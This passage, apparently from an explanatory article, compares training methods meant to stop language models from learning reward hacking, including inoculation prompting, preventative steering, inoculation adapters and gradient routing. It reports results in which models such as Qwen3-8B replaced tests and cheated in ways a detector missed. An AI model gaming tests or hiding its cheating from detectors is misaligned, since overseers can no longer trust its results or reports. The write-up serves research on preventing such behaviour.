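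Some of the measured benefit may come from changing the prompt rather than requesting the behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reran experiments from both original studies with irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus. If a model associates everything in the training data with a fixed prompt, removing that prompt can weaken both good and bad habits. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced misalignment, and rewording the inoculation prompt from example to example eliminated its benefit. But in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either habit. Riché and Warncke used weaker models than the original studies did, with only one run per result, and could not determine how much of the benefit this effect explains.

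Developers can weaken the remaining triggers by replacing some of the flawed answers that follow the inoculation prompt with clean ones. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a model trained this way showed much less of the behaviour under that prompt, but a substantial amount remained.

### Steering towards the behaviour

Preventative steering replaces the written request with a direct change to the model's internal activity. The developer records this activity on responses with and without the behaviour, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity during training makes the model act as though it already had the behaviour, so its weights should need to change less. After training, the developer stops adding it.

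Steering can help when a model refuses a written request or doesn't understand it. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases, including hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write. Inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods, while steering performed well in two of the three cases. They also developed the inoculation adapter, a small set of added weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. They keep this adapter attached and unchanged while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. This method worked in all three cases.

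Across nine experiments, the basic version of the inoculation adapter strongly suppressed unwanted behaviours, but the models learned less of the desired behaviour than with prompting or steering. The adapter left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. The results were too uncertain to establish which method is best overall, but a KL penalty applied to neutral prompts performed worst on average.

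### Confining the behaviour to removable parameters

Gradient routing controls which weights each response can change. Ward and colleagues call their version GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two equally sized groups of new neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. In Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7% to the model's parameters. Training then proceeds as follows:

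| Source of the response | Adapters in use | Update to the retain adapter | Update to the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Main task, flagged as cheating | Both | None | Doubled |
| Separate task without opportunities to cheat | Retain only | Normal | None |

At the end, the developer deletes the forget adapter and keeps the retain adapter.

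The detector never changes a response's reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. Doubling the update to the forget adapter makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, flagged responses would have less influence on training, and the detector would act as a mild penalty. The separate task trains the retain adapter to work alone, as it must once the forget adapter is deleted.

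Undetected cheating still updates both adapters. Ward and colleagues calculate an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the unflagged answers from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of all rewards in the group. If the four banana answers form one group, that average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.42, so the plain correct answer has an advantage of −0.12 and the one with "indeed" has +0.12. Both answers update the retain adapter, so this group trains it slightly towards using "indeed".

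Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the retain adapter may nevertheless learn little undetected cheating:

- If the model already earns the full reward through detected cheating, it has little to gain from discovering another form.
- If the forget adapter makes undetected cheating likely too, each undetected case is less surprising and causes a smaller update, as with inoculation.
- The forget adapter may already contain features useful for cheating, so it may absorb most of each update.

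The first explanation fits the Qwen3-8B experiment, in which the other forms of cheating never became more common. It cannot explain the toy tasks where the model kept cheating undetected throughout training. Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for the other two explanations.

### Results of the main comparison

With both adapters in place, Qwen3-8B replaced the test in up to 38% of its responses. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, all forms of cheating together fell to 1.6%. The model solved 79.2% of puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible, up from 60.2% before reward training. That is a gain of 19 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as about 16. When they updated both adapters on every response and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the extra parameters alone did not explain the result.

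Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating on the puzzles but did not eliminate it, and both led to lower puzzle scores than routing. The comparison somewhat disadvantages inoculation, because Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for routing, steering and the penalty but not for inoculation. When they changed half of the prompts so that cheating no longer earned a reward, inoculation matched routing on both cheating and puzzle performance. Including some prompts that reward only honest work may therefore matter as much as the choice between inoculation and routing.

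The models also differed on programming tasks that they had not seen in the main training. The cheating rates in the first and last rows are Ward and colleagues' own totals, and the others add together the forms of cheating that they report separately:

| Training on the puzzles | HumanEval: cheating | HumanEval: task score | LeetCode: cheating | LeetCode: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
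| Reward only | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| With a penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| With inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
| With preventative steering | 18.0% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| With routing, after deletion | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

Only routing kept cheating at or below its original level on both sets of tasks. But the separate clean task used for routing came from LeetCode, which gave the routed model relevant practice. Training on the clean task alone produced better LeetCode scores and slightly less cheating than routing, but hardly improved performance on the puzzles.

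### Costs and limits of routing

Routing often led to lower task scores than a penalty in the toy experiments. Unflagged responses update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the task may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. A model can also start cheating in every response, leaving no honest attempts to reinforce. This happened in one version of a sorting task, where even routing could not teach the model to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts more worthwhile.

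How well routing works also depends on which forms of cheating the detector can recognise. In a toy addition task, Ward and colleagues swapped the forms it could and could not recognise, and the model then cheated about 60% of the time even after they deleted the forget adapter. But in the toy tasks, routing often reduced cheating considerably when the detector flagged only 10% of the cases it could recognise. Missing cases at random may therefore do less harm than recognising the wrong forms of cheating.

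The separate clean task can be hard to find. Leaving it out made no significant difference on Countdown-Code but reduced performance almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks. For the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues had substituted the original task for the clean one and added a penalty for flagged responses. This substitute exposes the retain adapter to some of the pressure to evade detection that routing is meant to avoid.

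The reward-training experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and detectors that follow simple rules. Detectors based on language models may fail in less predictable ways. Ward and colleagues also tried an SFT version on Qwen3-32B, using recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings showed cheating, and they labelled only a fifth of those. When they told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. Both the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on roughly 30%. Filtering kept examples of cheating out of the training data but did not reduce the model's existing tendency to cheat when told to. Each method had only one training run, and without the instruction to cheat, routing had no clear advantage over most of the others.

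A developer with several detectors can use some for penalties and others for routing. At least one should play no part in training, so that it can detect cheating that has shifted into forms the others miss.
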